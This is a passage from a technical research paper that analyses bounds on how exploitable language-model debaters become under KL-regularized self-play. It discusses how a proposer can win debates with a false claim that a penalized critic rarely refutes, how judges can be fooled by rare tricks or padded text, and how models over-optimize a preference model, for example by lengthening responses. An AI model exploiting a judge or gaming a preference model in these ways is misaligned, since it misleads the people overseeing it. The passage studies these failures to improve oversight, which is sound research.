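| 23.5 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 235 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,350 | 0.0004 |

Resets make the unpenalized game easier to solve. By the convergence rate above, 2,350 rounds at τ = 0.01 need about 24 million updates in total to shrink the distance by a factor of e in every round, while a single round with the tiny penalty needs 55 billion. But resets let the policy move just as far from the original reference.

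### What Magnetic Preference Optimization proves and measures

Wang and colleagues use resets to train language models in the preference game of Munos and colleagues. They prove that each exact regularized equilibrium is closer, in KL divergence, to the set of the original game's Nash equilibria than the one before. The sequence therefore converges to an equilibrium of the original game. This result applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store the earlier ones.

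That theorem sets no limit on the number of resets. A further result is that exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√K after K resets, but the constants depend on the game and could be very large for free text. The proof also assumes a smooth penalty and at one point replaces it with squared Euclidean distance. KL divergence is not smooth in the required sense, because its gradient grows without limit as a text's probability approaches zero. The rate therefore does not directly apply to the method's KL penalty.

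The practical algorithm differs from the theory in another way. It replaces the reference and the opponent together, after a set number of updates, and freezes both until the next reset. The policy thus trains against an old copy of itself instead of an opponent that adapts at the same time. If each round ran to its optimum, the new policy would be the best penalized reply to the old one:

x_(k+1)(a) ∝ x_k(a) · exp( u(a, x_k)/τ ).

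This is the multiplicative weights update, a classic learning rule whose average policy converges to equilibrium, though its latest policy can keep cycling. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also describes the method as multiplicative weights with several policy updates per iteration.

The telescoping sum above requires each player's policy to be a reply to the opponent's current policy, but here it is a reply to the previous one. The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights, with a well-chosen step size, is a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). By this bound, reaching exploitability of 0.1 in the standard example takes about 2.35 million rounds, a thousand times as many as with exact equilibria.

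Wang and colleagues ran three or four rounds of self-play with penalty strengths of 0.2 to 0.3. On one set of safety prompts, Gemma-2B's average harmfulness score from a separate model fell from 6.37 before self-play to −11.38 after three rounds, where lower is safer. Training on the same prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. The larger Llama-3-8B's average on a set of general benchmarks rose slightly over four rounds, from 33.16 to 33.95.

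A version with a fixed reference did worse than the version with resets. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that a fixed reference keeps the model closer to where it started, so it has less room to improve in a few rounds. We can't tell these explanations apart from the language model results, because exploitability was measured only in Kuhn poker.

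### What a fixed reference can preserve

Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO) keeps the original reference throughout. Tang and colleagues start from SPPO, an existing self-play method, and add a penalty for moving away from that reference. They prove that an idealized version converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, at a rate that, like Sokota and colleagues', does not depend directly on the number of texts. But the theorem does not bound exploitability in the original game. If we use the worst-case bound to get from the penalized game to the original one, the result again includes the 23,520 nats.

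Tang and colleagues' experiments show what can happen without an anchor. They ran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine iterations, with a small preference model (0.4 billion parameters) as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third iteration and fell to 22.9% by the eighth. Meanwhile, the average response length grew from 1,802 in the first iteration to 3,402 in the ninth. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization, meaning that the model learned to score well with the preference model in ways that did not improve its answers.

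With the penalty, the model needed only three iterations to reach 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for the published SPPO results. The gain was 4.9 percentage points for LLaMA-8B but only 1.3 for Gemma-2B. The comparison probably favours RSPO somewhat, because Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model but ran their replication of SPPO with default settings. The best version for Mistral-7B also combined the KL divergence used here with its reverse, which swaps the policy and the reference.

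RSPO's penalty weights, mostly between 0.1 and 1, are not directly comparable with τ. Its loss multiplies payoffs by a learning rate before adding the penalty, so the penalty per nat, measured in units of payoff, also depends on that rate.

Tang and colleagues also give a small numerical example in which the judge's payoffs are slightly wrong. Self-play without a penalty moves past the true equilibrium to the equilibrium of the faulty payoffs, while a well-tuned penalty stops it near the true one. In this example, the reference and the faulty equilibrium are on opposite sides of the true equilibrium, so stopping partway is bound to help. If the reference were on the same side as the faulty equilibrium but further from the true one, the penalty would stop the policy before it reached either.

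The two sets of results are compatible, because a few resets can improve a model that a fixed reference would hold back, while longer training without a fixed reference can make it worse. Wang and colleagues stopped after three or four rounds, about where SPPO's win rate began to fall in the other study. Four exact rounds at a strength of 0.3 would still leave a bound of 1,764 in the standard example.

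## Whether the bound is loose or the worst case is real

We can't infer from a bound of 235 how exploitable the trained debaters are, or even that they are exploitable. Suppose that, in the standard example with uniform references, the judge gives 1 to half of the proposer's possible texts and 0 to the other half, whatever the critic writes. The regularized proposer then writes a losing text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, so exploitability is practically zero even though the bound is still 235.

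Other games with the same τ and the same number of texts have exploitability close to 1, so the worst case does occur in some games. Whether it occurs in debates depends on how much they resemble those games.

### A game that nearly reaches the bound

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual explanation of the logarithm for a single learner, which is that entropy never exceeds log|A|, so the policy that is best with the penalty is approximately optimal without it. A simple game shows that the logarithm can't be replaced by a much smaller function of τ and |A|.

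Suppose the proposer can write N texts. One of them scores Δ more than each of the others, whatever the critic does, and the reference is uniform. The softmax multiplies the winning text's odds by e^(Δ/τ), so the proposer writes one of the other N − 1 texts with probability (N − 1)/(e^(Δ/τ) + N − 1). Each of those costs it Δ, which gives

loss = Δ (N − 1) / ( e^(Δ/τ) + N − 1 ).

If Δ is well above τ ln N, the exponential dominates and the loss is tiny. If Δ is a little below τ ln N, the proposer almost never writes the winning text and loses nearly all of Δ. The table shows the Δ that causes the largest loss for texts of different lengths, with τ = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 128,000.

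| Tokens in the text | Proposer's part of the bound | Most damaging Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.470 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| 8 | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 1 | nearly 1 |

The loss is 73% of the bound for a single token and 94% for eight. For 1,000 tokens, with τ small enough to bring the bound below 1, the loss would be 99.9% of the bound. The terms that the derivation drops from the deviation identity are small in this game, so dropping them loosens the bound only slightly.

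Both players can be in this position at once. Suppose the payoff starts at 0.5, rises by 0.5 if the proposer writes its one special text, and falls by 0.5 if the critic writes its own. At τ = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, both players almost never write their special texts. Each could gain 0.5 by switching to its special text, so total exploitability is almost 1. Knowing only τ and the number of texts, we can't prove a bound much tighter than the smaller of the worst-case bound and 1.

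For a fixed game, the bound becomes much looser as τ shrinks. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that, for a single decision-maker, the loss eventually falls exponentially in 1/τ, not just in proportion to τ. It also proves a lower bound that matches up to polynomial factors. The rate depends on how far the best suboptimal action falls short of the optimum.

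For text, τ may have to be very small before the loss drops. If Δ = 0.3 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the loss is almost the full 0.3 at τ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ but only 0.3 × e⁻²⁴⁰ at τ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The standard τ of 0.01 is about 400 times too large for this drop to occur. Müller and Cayci's general upper bound becomes useful only at an even smaller τ, falling below 1 in this example at about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

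The exponential rate also doesn't hold in every game, because some equilibria require a player to mix. If the only equilibrium has the proposer choosing between two texts with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the deviation identity with a uniform reference gives a gain from deviating of about 0.27τ for small τ, which shrinks only in proportion to τ.

### How rare a winning argument can be

Many wordings of an argument can win, so the useful quantity is the total probability that the reference gives to all of them. Call this ρ, and suppose these texts all score Δ more than the rest. Their log-odds start at about −ln(1/ρ) when ρ is small, and the softmax adds Δ/τ nats, as the single-model derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also shows. The winning texts become more likely than not when

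Δ > τ ln(1/ρ), approximately.

The right-hand side, τ ln(1/ρ), is also the smallest regularization penalty possible for a player who always makes the winning argument. Müller and Cayci prove that the smallest KL divergence between the reference and any policy that writes only texts from a given set is exactly ln(1/ρ). The policy that attains this minimum keeps the reference's relative probabilities within the set and gives all other texts probability zero.

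At τ = 0.01, an argument that appears in 1 in 1,000 texts from the reference has to gain about 0.07 to become the usual choice, and one that appears in 1 in a billion has to gain 0.21. The largest possible gain is 1, so no argument rarer than e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴³, can become the usual choice. At τ = 0.1, the limit is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

In a debate, the rare text could be the one refutation that exposes a subtle error. Suppose the proposer claims that a certain 100-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 50-digit primes. The critic can refute the claim by stating either factor, and a judge with a computer can check the division. If the critic's reference can only guess at the digits, stating a factor requires a divergence of about 115 nats from the reference, which carries a penalty of 1.15 at τ = 0.01. The regularized critic then gives the refutation less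 than once in a million debates, even if it would turn a certain loss into a certain win. A proposer who relies on the false claim wins almost every debate against this critic but would lose every debate against an opponent who states a factor. At τ = 0.001 the penalty would be 0.115, and the trained critic would state a factor.

The rule depends on how rare an argument is and how much it gains, not on whether it is true. It blocks a rare refutation for the same reason it blocks a rare trick that fools the judge. Developers who lower τ to let the refutation in also let in tricks of the same rarity and gain.

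These thresholds describe the exact regularized equilibrium, but training on sampled debates can reinforce a refutation only after the critic has produced it. If the critic starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the refutation in each debate, there is about a 0.1% chance that it appears in a million debates, even though the equilibrium critic would use it for any gain above 0.21.

The penalized score doesn't reveal the problem either, because exploitability is zero at this equilibrium when the penalties are counted. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly notes that a learner who repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions can have very low penalized regret without achieving the lowest possible regret in the original rewards.

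The regularized equilibrium gives every text a positive probability, provided the reference does, but that probability can be too small to matter. The critic in the example has a positive probability of stating the factor and still loses almost every debate. Some papers nevertheless present positive probability as reassuring. Cen and colleagues write that putting positive probability on every action guards against adversaries, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that its text generator cannot collapse to a deterministic policy.

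### Uniform and language-model references

With a uniform reference over tokens, the failure is real for almost any debate, because readable text is so rare among all strings of tokens.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to several readable questions. The longest has 30 words, or roughly 37 tokens, and a log-probability of −83 after a short introduction to its topic. That is about 2.25 nats per token, compared with 11.76 under the uniform reference. If a model can predict 1,000-token arguments about equally well, each has a probability of around e⁻²²⁵⁰. Probabilities sum to at most one, so there can be at most about e²²⁵⁰ such arguments among the e¹¹⁷⁶⁰ possible texts, a share of about e⁻⁹⁵¹⁰. At 5 nats per token, the share would still be only about e⁻⁶⁷⁶⁰.

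At τ = 0.01, payoffs can multiply a text's odds by at most e¹⁰⁰, which is enough to determine about eight of its 1,000 tokens. The rest stay random, so both debaters write noise at equilibrium. If the judge chooses at random between two noise texts but always prefers a readable argument to noise, each player could gain 0.5 by switching to a readable argument. Exploitability, the sum of these gains, is then close to 1, so the worst case that the vacuous bound allows nearly occurs. This would not hold for a judge who is swayed by a few meaningful words surrounded by noise.

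Replacing the uniform reference with a language model makes the bound worse. In the earlier example, where the least likely token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound rises to 461. It becomes infinite if the model is truncated so that it samples only from the more likely tokens at each step. The penalized policy can then never write the excluded texts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Truncation excludes many ordinary texts along with the strange ones. If it removes the least likely 1% of probability at each step, only about 1 in 23,000 of the 1,000-token texts sampled from the full model survive. An outside opponent can still write the excluded texts.

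*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a related problem for Gaussian policies, where the divergence grows without limit as the reference's variance shrinks to zero. It suggests a lower limit on the variance. The equivalent for text would be to mix a small share of uniformly random tokens, say 1%, into the reference. No token would then have a probability below 0.01/128,000, so the bound would be at most 327, which is finite again but still vacuous.

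Actual play may still be far better with the language model as the reference. Readable text has a probability close to one under this reference, so the players incur almost no regularization penalty for writing it. The table compares the two references at τ = 0.01, using the estimate of 2.25 nats per token.

| | Uniform reference | Language-model reference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 235 | 461, or infinite with truncation |
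| Price of always writing readable text | about 95 | near 0 |
| Price of always making a point found in 1 in 1,000 readable texts | about 95 | 0.07 |

If that point gains 0.2 with the judge, a proposer with the language-model reference loses only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ by following its regularized policy. The worst-case bound ranks the two references in the wrong order because the least likely text is probably gibberish that no opponent would want to write. This argument covers only points that the model already makes now and then, which excludes the 50-digit factor because it is too rare, even though it is readable and decisive.

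### Vacuous bounds in deep learning

Researchers have had a similar problem explaining why neural networks work on data they haven't seen. A generalization bound limits a model's error on new data, using its training error and a measure of how many models training could have chosen. For large networks, traditional bounds on the error are often above 100%, even when the networks perform well. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes theory to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep learning. This theory replaces the count of possible models with the KL divergence between the distribution over models that training produces and a prior chosen in advance.

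The closest parallel to the debate bound is in Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They search for short text prompts that turn a pretrained model into an image classifier, with one prompt of L tokens for each of K classes. With a vocabulary of V tokens and n training images, counting all possible prompts gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

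test error ≤ training error + √( ( LK ln V + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n ).

The term LK ln V is the same logarithm that makes the debate bound vacuous. Akinwande and colleagues replace it, apart from small corrections, with the negative log-probability of the chosen prompts under a language model. With 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this change lowers the bound on test error from 1.675 to 0.634. The actual test error was 0.138, so the classifier worked well even though its first bound was vacuous.

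Madras and colleagues applied the same idea to hate-speech detection with at most 160 examples. A handwritten prompt had a bound of 1.977 and a test error of 0.145. They then searched for a prompt that minimized the bound, using a prior that already described the task, and found "Is this hate speech?", which had a bound of 0.468 and a test error of 0.112. Part of the drop in the bound comes from testing the second prompt on more examples. With equal numbers of examples, the handwritten prompt's bound is 0.818.

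Lotfi and co-authors extended non-vacuous bounds to the pre-training of language models by measuring how far a model can be compressed. A non-vacuous bound can still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits.

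Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a much tighter bound for a four-billion-parameter model. They train a strong model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They then train a copy to imitate it, adjusting only a few numbers, and round each of those numbers to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

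The number of possible texts doesn't appear in Zhu and colleagues' bound, even though the model writes free text. They treat each answer as a fixed function of the question, the model and some random noise. They can then estimate average accuracy from samples, and the bound has to account only for the size of the compressed change to the model.

Debate can borrow the idea of replacing a count of all texts with a measured distance from a language model. But a generalization bound divides the logarithm by the number of examples, n, so more examples eventually make the bound informative even with a uniform prior. The debate bound instead multiplies the logarithm by τ, and further training at the same τ doesn't reduce this term.

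A more serious difference is that debate has an adversary. The complexity term in a generalization bound depends on the model or prompt that the developers choose, so they can search for one that keeps the term small, as Madras and colleagues did. The divergence in the debate bound is that of the best response, which depends on the game, and compressing the proposer doesn't limit what its opponent can write.

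Generalization bounds also describe average performance on a fixed distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the questions come from a different distribution, unless labelled data from it are available. An opponent in a debate can study the proposer and then change the distribution. If a proposer wins all 10,000 test debates against replies sampled from the trained critic, we can be 95% confident that it loses at most about 0.03% of such debates. But if the critic gives a certain winning reply once in a billion debates, an opponent who knows that reply can use it every time.

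## Bounds from effective support size

A trained debater uses only a small share of the texts it could write, and its entropy measures the size of that share. If both references are uniform, this entropy can replace the logarithm of the number of actions in the bound.

Writing each divergence from the uniform reference as log|A| minus the policy's entropy cancels log|A| from the deviation identity:

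u(x′, y_τ) − u(x_τ, y_τ) = τ [ H(x_τ) − H(x′) − KL(x′‖x_τ) ].

Dropping the two subtracted terms, and doing the same for the critic, gives the entropy bound:

gap(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ H(x_τ) + H(y_τ) ].

A policy's effective support size is the exponential of its entropy. If the proposer's policy has an effective support size of 1,000, meaning it is as uncertain as a fair choice among 1,000 texts, its part of the bound at τ = 0.01 is 0.01 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.07. The bound covers every deviation, including to texts that the trained policy almost never writes. With a uniform reference, a text can be rare at equilibrium only because its payoff is low.

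Weed (2018) proves the one-player version in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, showing that the loss is at most τ [ H(x_τ) − H(x*) ], where x* is any optimal solution. The proof takes one line, because the penalized solution x_τ must score at least as well as x* on the penalized objective. For two players, *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves a quantum version of the worst-case bound. Its proof contains the entropies of the two equilibrium strategies, then replaces them with the logarithms of the dimensions.

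Weed's result also keeps the entropy of the optimum, which we can do in a debate. Let x̂ be any best response to y_τ and ŷ any best response to x_τ. Then

gap(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ H(x_τ) − H(x̂) + H(y_τ) − H(ŷ) ].

In the earlier two-text example with a uniform reference, the proposer's entropy is 0.191 nats, so its part of the bound falls from 0.069 to 0.019, close to the true loss of 0.014. The critic's replies don't matter in that game, so the critic stays uniform over its two texts and still adds 0.069 to the entropy bound. But the uniform policy is a best response, so the version that subtracts H(ŷ) reduces the critic's part to zero.

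### Away from the exact equilibrium

Real training stops somewhere short of the penalized equilibrium. For any pair of policies, still with uniform references, we have to add the exploitability that remains in the penalized game:

gap(x, y) ≤ gap_τ(x, y) + τ [ H(x) + H(y) ].

This follows from writing each original payoff as a penalized payoff minus its penalties. Cen and colleagues split the gap similarly but replace the entropies with their maximum values.

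A policy can't improve this bound just by becoming less random. The penalized game rewards entropy, so a drop in H(x) makes x worse in that game. When we write out gap_τ, the entropies of the current policies cancel, and the right-hand side becomes

max over x′ of [ u(x′, y) + τH(x′) ] − min over y′ of [ u(x, y′) − τH(y′) ].

Setting x′ and y′ to the uniform policies shows how small this can be. Each entropy is then the full logarithm, and the two payoffs differ by at most 1, so the right-hand side is at least

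τ ( log|A| + log|B| ) − 1.

The entropy bound is therefore never more than 1 below the worst-case bound. In the standard example, it lowers the bound from 235 to 234 at best. It can be informative for texts of up to eight tokens per player, compared with four for the worst-case bound. The improvement is small because both players still write almost nothing but noise.

Debaters that write readable text can have far lower entropy, but only because their reference is already concentrated on readable text.

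### Why a language-model reference breaks the bound

With a uniform reference, every text has the same value of ln(1/p(a)), which is why log|A| cancels. A language model gives different texts very different probabilities. Write S for the average of ln(1/p(a)) over texts from the trained policy. Then KL(x_τ‖p) = S − H(x_τ), and the identity gives, for a switch to a single text a,

u(a, y_τ) − u(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ H(x_τ) + ln(1/p(a)) − S ].

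The entropy bound still holds against any text that is at least as likely under the reference as the trained policy's average text, in the sense that ln(1/p(a)) ≤ S. For a rarer text, the extra rarity adds to the possible gain, and no entropy of the trained policy limits how much.

The entropy formula can fail badly, as it does for the critic that could refute a false claim by stating a 50-digit factor. At τ = 0.01, the trained critic states the factor with probability only about e⁻¹⁵. If its reference writes one stock reply the rest of the time, the trained critic's entropy is 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which contributes only 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the entropy formula, even though the critic would gain almost 1 by switching to the factor.

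Entropy here can be low either because the critic found the best reply or because its reference offered only one reply to begin with, and the entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Measured branching factors

Measurements on language models still give an idea of how far entropy could shrink the bound for ordinary deviations, those no rarer than the trained policy's average text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, which is the effective support size per token:

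branching factor = exp( H / L ),

where H is the entropy of a whole text of L tokens. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it chose between two equally likely tokens at every step.

Computing H exactly would require summing over every possible text, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled texts per prompt. For short texts, they average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all steps. For longer texts, they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation. They prove that the two averages converge as the text gets longer.

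They compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Aligned models have had further training to follow instructions and match human preferences. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with a nucleus threshold of p = 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Alignment made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall and up to ten times smaller at the first positions, where it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

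Newer models have similar branching factors. Yang and colleagues found roughly 1.1 to 1.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Alignment reduced the branching factor less in OLMo-2 than in the Llama models. When another set of models wrote stories, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example responses and to 2.17 after either of two kinds of preference training.

Qwen3-8B's reasoning also has low entropy at most tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model answer competition mathematics questions and calculated the entropy of over a million untruncated next-token distributions. About half of the entropies were below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. The average must therefore be at least 0.13 nats, which corresponds to a branching factor of at least 1.14. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where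 the reasoning could take a different direction.

The table shows what these branching factors would give at τ = 0.01 if they stayed constant along the text and applied to both players. The last column gives the longest text for which the entropy formula stays below 1.

| Branching factor | Nats per token | Formula for 1,000 tokens each | Longest informative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | 1.40 | 28 | 35 tokens |
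| 2.17 | 0.77 | 15 | 64 tokens |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 6.7 | 148 tokens |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 274 tokens |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 524 tokens |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1,024 tokens |

A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 65 times fewer nats per token than the uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens, but the formula still gives a vacuous bound for two 1,000-token texts. Adding 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each argument would raise the bound to at least 80, even at Qwen3-8B's minimum of 0.13 nats per token.

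The theorem's guarantees do not cover the measured models, because these models were not trained to equilibrium in a penalized debate and their references were not uniform. The figures in the table only illustrate scale.

The estimates are also likely to be too low. Yang and colleagues found that the estimated branching factor kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, because small samples miss unlikely continuations. They describe their absolute values as lower bounds. Nucleus sampling lowers entropy further by discarding unlikely tokens. An upper bound on exploitability needs an entropy estimate that is, if anything, too high.

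The total entropy of a text also includes uncertainty about when it ends. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) handles this by treating the end of the text as a possible next step. Multiplying an average entropy per token by an average length can give the wrong total. Suppose half of a model's texts have 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each and the other half have 1,900 tokens at 0.1 nats each. Averaged over texts, the entropy is 0.3 nats per token and the length is 1,000 tokens, which multiply to 300 nats, but the average total per text is 120 nats.

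### Whether the growth stays linear

Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually declines as a text goes on. If it levels off above 1, each token still adds at least a fixed amount to the total entropy, so the formula's value keeps growing in proportion to length. It grows more slowly than that only if the branching factor approaches 1. For example, if the entropy at token t fell as 1/t, the total would grow as the logarithm of the length.

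For the formula to stay below 1 at τ = 0.01, each player's whole text can have at most 50 nats of entropy on average. That allows a branching factor of 1.05 over 1,000 tokens but only 1.0016 over 31,000. The published measurements don't establish that models' branching factors are this close to 1 over such lengths.

The decline may also have little to do with the model settling on an argument. It appeared even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and aligned models. They conclude that models tend to become more predictable as they condition on their own text.

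In a debate, the opponent keeps adding text that the model did not write. Yang and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving models a task, a partial plan and a message about what happened next. In one example, a robot carrying a package learned that a cart was blocking its corridor. The branching factor was higher after unexpected messages like this than after reports of normal progress, although the difference was small for the most heavily aligned models. Entropy measured in debates against a familiar opponent may therefore underestimate the entropy against a new one.

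### Entropy over wordings and entropy over meanings

Much of a text's entropy comes from wording choices that make no difference to the judge. The version of the bound that subtracts the best response's entropy can remove that entropy.

Suppose every text the proposer can write belongs to one of 1,000 arguments, each with 10^1,000 wordings, and the judge treats all wordings of an argument alike. The reference is uniform, so the equilibrium policy spreads evenly over the wordings of any argument it uses. If it also spreads evenly over 20 arguments, its entropy is ln 20 for the argument plus about 2,303 nats for the wording. At τ = 0.01, the proposer's part of the entropy bound is 23. A best response can also spread evenly over the 10^1,000 wordings of its argument, so subtracting its entropy from the equilibrium policy's reduces the proposer's part to at most 0.01 × ln 20, or 0.03.

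This works because every argument has the same number of wordings. If some arguments have more wordings than others, a uniform reference over texts is no longer uniform over arguments. An argument with few wordings is then rare under the reference, and switching to it can gain more than the bound computed from the entropy over arguments. For example, there are far fewer ways to state a 50-digit factor than a vague objection. If the reference is a language model, an argument can also be rare because the model seldom produces it in any wording.

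Researchers estimate semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy to order training questions by difficulty, and token entropy to decide where in a response to apply a stronger KL penalty.

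For the debate bound, each group would have to contain texts that affect the judge in the same way. Two texts with the same meaning can affect the judge differently. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs favoured longer critiques, so a padded version of an argument would belong in a different group from a short one. Sampling also misses rare groups. An argument that the model makes 1% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 samples.

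Token entropy can overstate or understate how much a model's possible texts differ. Yang and colleagues compare a model that chooses evenly between two near-synonyms with one that picks the same token 99% of the time and otherwise continues in a completely different way. The first has a branching factor of 2 at that step and the second about 1.06, but the second can produce a more surprising text, and in a debate its rare continuation could be the winning argument.

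### Entropy collapse

Training can make the entropy formula small without finding an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of texts that scored well, which leaves less probability for alternatives. The model then tries fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to discover a better one. Researchers call this loss of randomness entropy collapse.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. If two debaters writing 700 tokens each had these entropies per token, the formula's value at τ = 0.01 would fall from 2.6 to 0.98, and a training failure would have turned it from vacuous to informative.

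Falling entropy can also be a sign of successful learning. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over long tasks, therefore treats a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has stopped improving. When both happen, it returns to an earlier version of the model and trains with a stronger incentive for randomness. In a debate, the reward is also an unreliable signal, since a weak opponent can make it rise.

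Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems to study entropy collapse in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Without a reward for entropy, accuracy on a competition test rose quickly, then levelled off as entropy collapsed. When they kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy kept rising and ended higher. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for instruction following. Training also made the model more confident in both its correct and its incorrect answers, and narrowed the difference in confidence between them. These tasks had no opponent, but the results give little reason to treat low entropy as evidence of good play.

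A simple game shows that collapsed policies can be exploitable even when the entropy formula gives zero. The proposer chooses one of two arguments, and the critic simultaneously prepares a rebuttal to one of them. The proposer wins if the critic prepared for the other argument. At equilibrium, both players choose at random and each wins half the time. Suppose instead that the proposer always makes the first argument and the critic always rebuts it. Both entropies are then zero, and so is the entropy formula. But the proposer could win every debate by switching to the second argument, so exploitability is 1. The formula omits gap_τ, which is large here because neither policy is near the penalized equilibrium.

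Some developers remove the KL penalty when they train reasoning models. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) removes it on the grounds that its effect is often negligible or harmful for such tasks. With τ = 0, the entropy formula is zero for any policies, and the penalized game is the same as the original game. The inequality then reduces to gap ≤ gap, so the only way to learn how exploitable the policies are is to look for deviations that beat them.

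## Bounds from the honest policy's divergence

With a language-model reference, the entropy formula can fail to account for replies that the reference rarely produces. A guarantee based on the honest policy's divergence, KL(x*‖p), holds for any reference. It compares the trained proposer only with x*, so strange texts that no one would want to write don't affect it. It is narrower than a bound on exploitability, since it limits only how far the trained proposer's guaranteed payoff can fall below that of an optimal honest policy.

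### A penalty on the proposer alone

Suppose the proposer pays for leaving its reference but the critic doesn't. Write w(x) for the payoff that a policy x guarantees, which is the minimum of u(x, y) over all critics y. The regularized proposer x_τ maximizes

w(x) − τ KL(x‖p),

so it scores at least as well on this objective as x* does. If x* is optimal in the original game, w(x*) equals the value of the game, v. Rearranging gives the one-sided guarantee:

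w(x_τ) ≥ v − τ [ KL(x*‖p) − KL(x_τ‖p) ].

This bound applies Weed's one-line argument to the guaranteed payoff and has no term for the number of actions. The second divergence measures how far the trained proposer has already moved from p, and it lowers the bound on the loss. Developers can estimate this divergence by averaging the log-ratio of x_τ to p over texts sampled from x_τ.

In the opening example, honesty earns 0.6 against a rebuttal and misleading earns 0.2. If the proposer's reference policy is honest 1% of the time and τ = 0.1, the critic always rebuts, the proposer is honest 36% of the time, and the proposer's guaranteed payoff is 0.342. The divergence from the reference is 4.61 nats for the honest policy and 0.99 nats for the proposer's regularized policy, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.1 × 3.61 = 0.239. The bound is 0.103 below the guaranteed payoff because the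 comparison leaves out τ KL(x*‖x_τ), which is the loss in the result of Zhang and colleagues.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses a similar comparison, but its proof replaces each divergence with its largest possible value at every step, which gives a worst-case bound. Keeping the divergence of x* avoids that replacement.

If training stops while the policies still have a gap of δ in the one-sided penalized game, the guarantee falls by δ. Removing the critic's penalty lets the critic use a 50-digit factor at equilibrium but doesn't help it find one, so δ can stay large even after both models stop changing.

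Penalizing the critic also stabilizes it and stops it from drifting towards texts that exploit the judge, so developers may prefer to penalize both players.

### Penalties on both players

At the equilibrium of the two-sided game, no critic y can lower the penalized payoff by replacing y_τ, and the proposer can't raise it by switching to x*. Combining these two conditions gives

u(x_τ, y) − τ KL(x_τ‖p) + τ KL(y‖q) ≥ u(x*, y_τ) − τ KL(x*‖p) + τ KL(y_τ‖q).

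The honest policy earns at least v against y_τ. Rearranging gives the two-sided guarantee:

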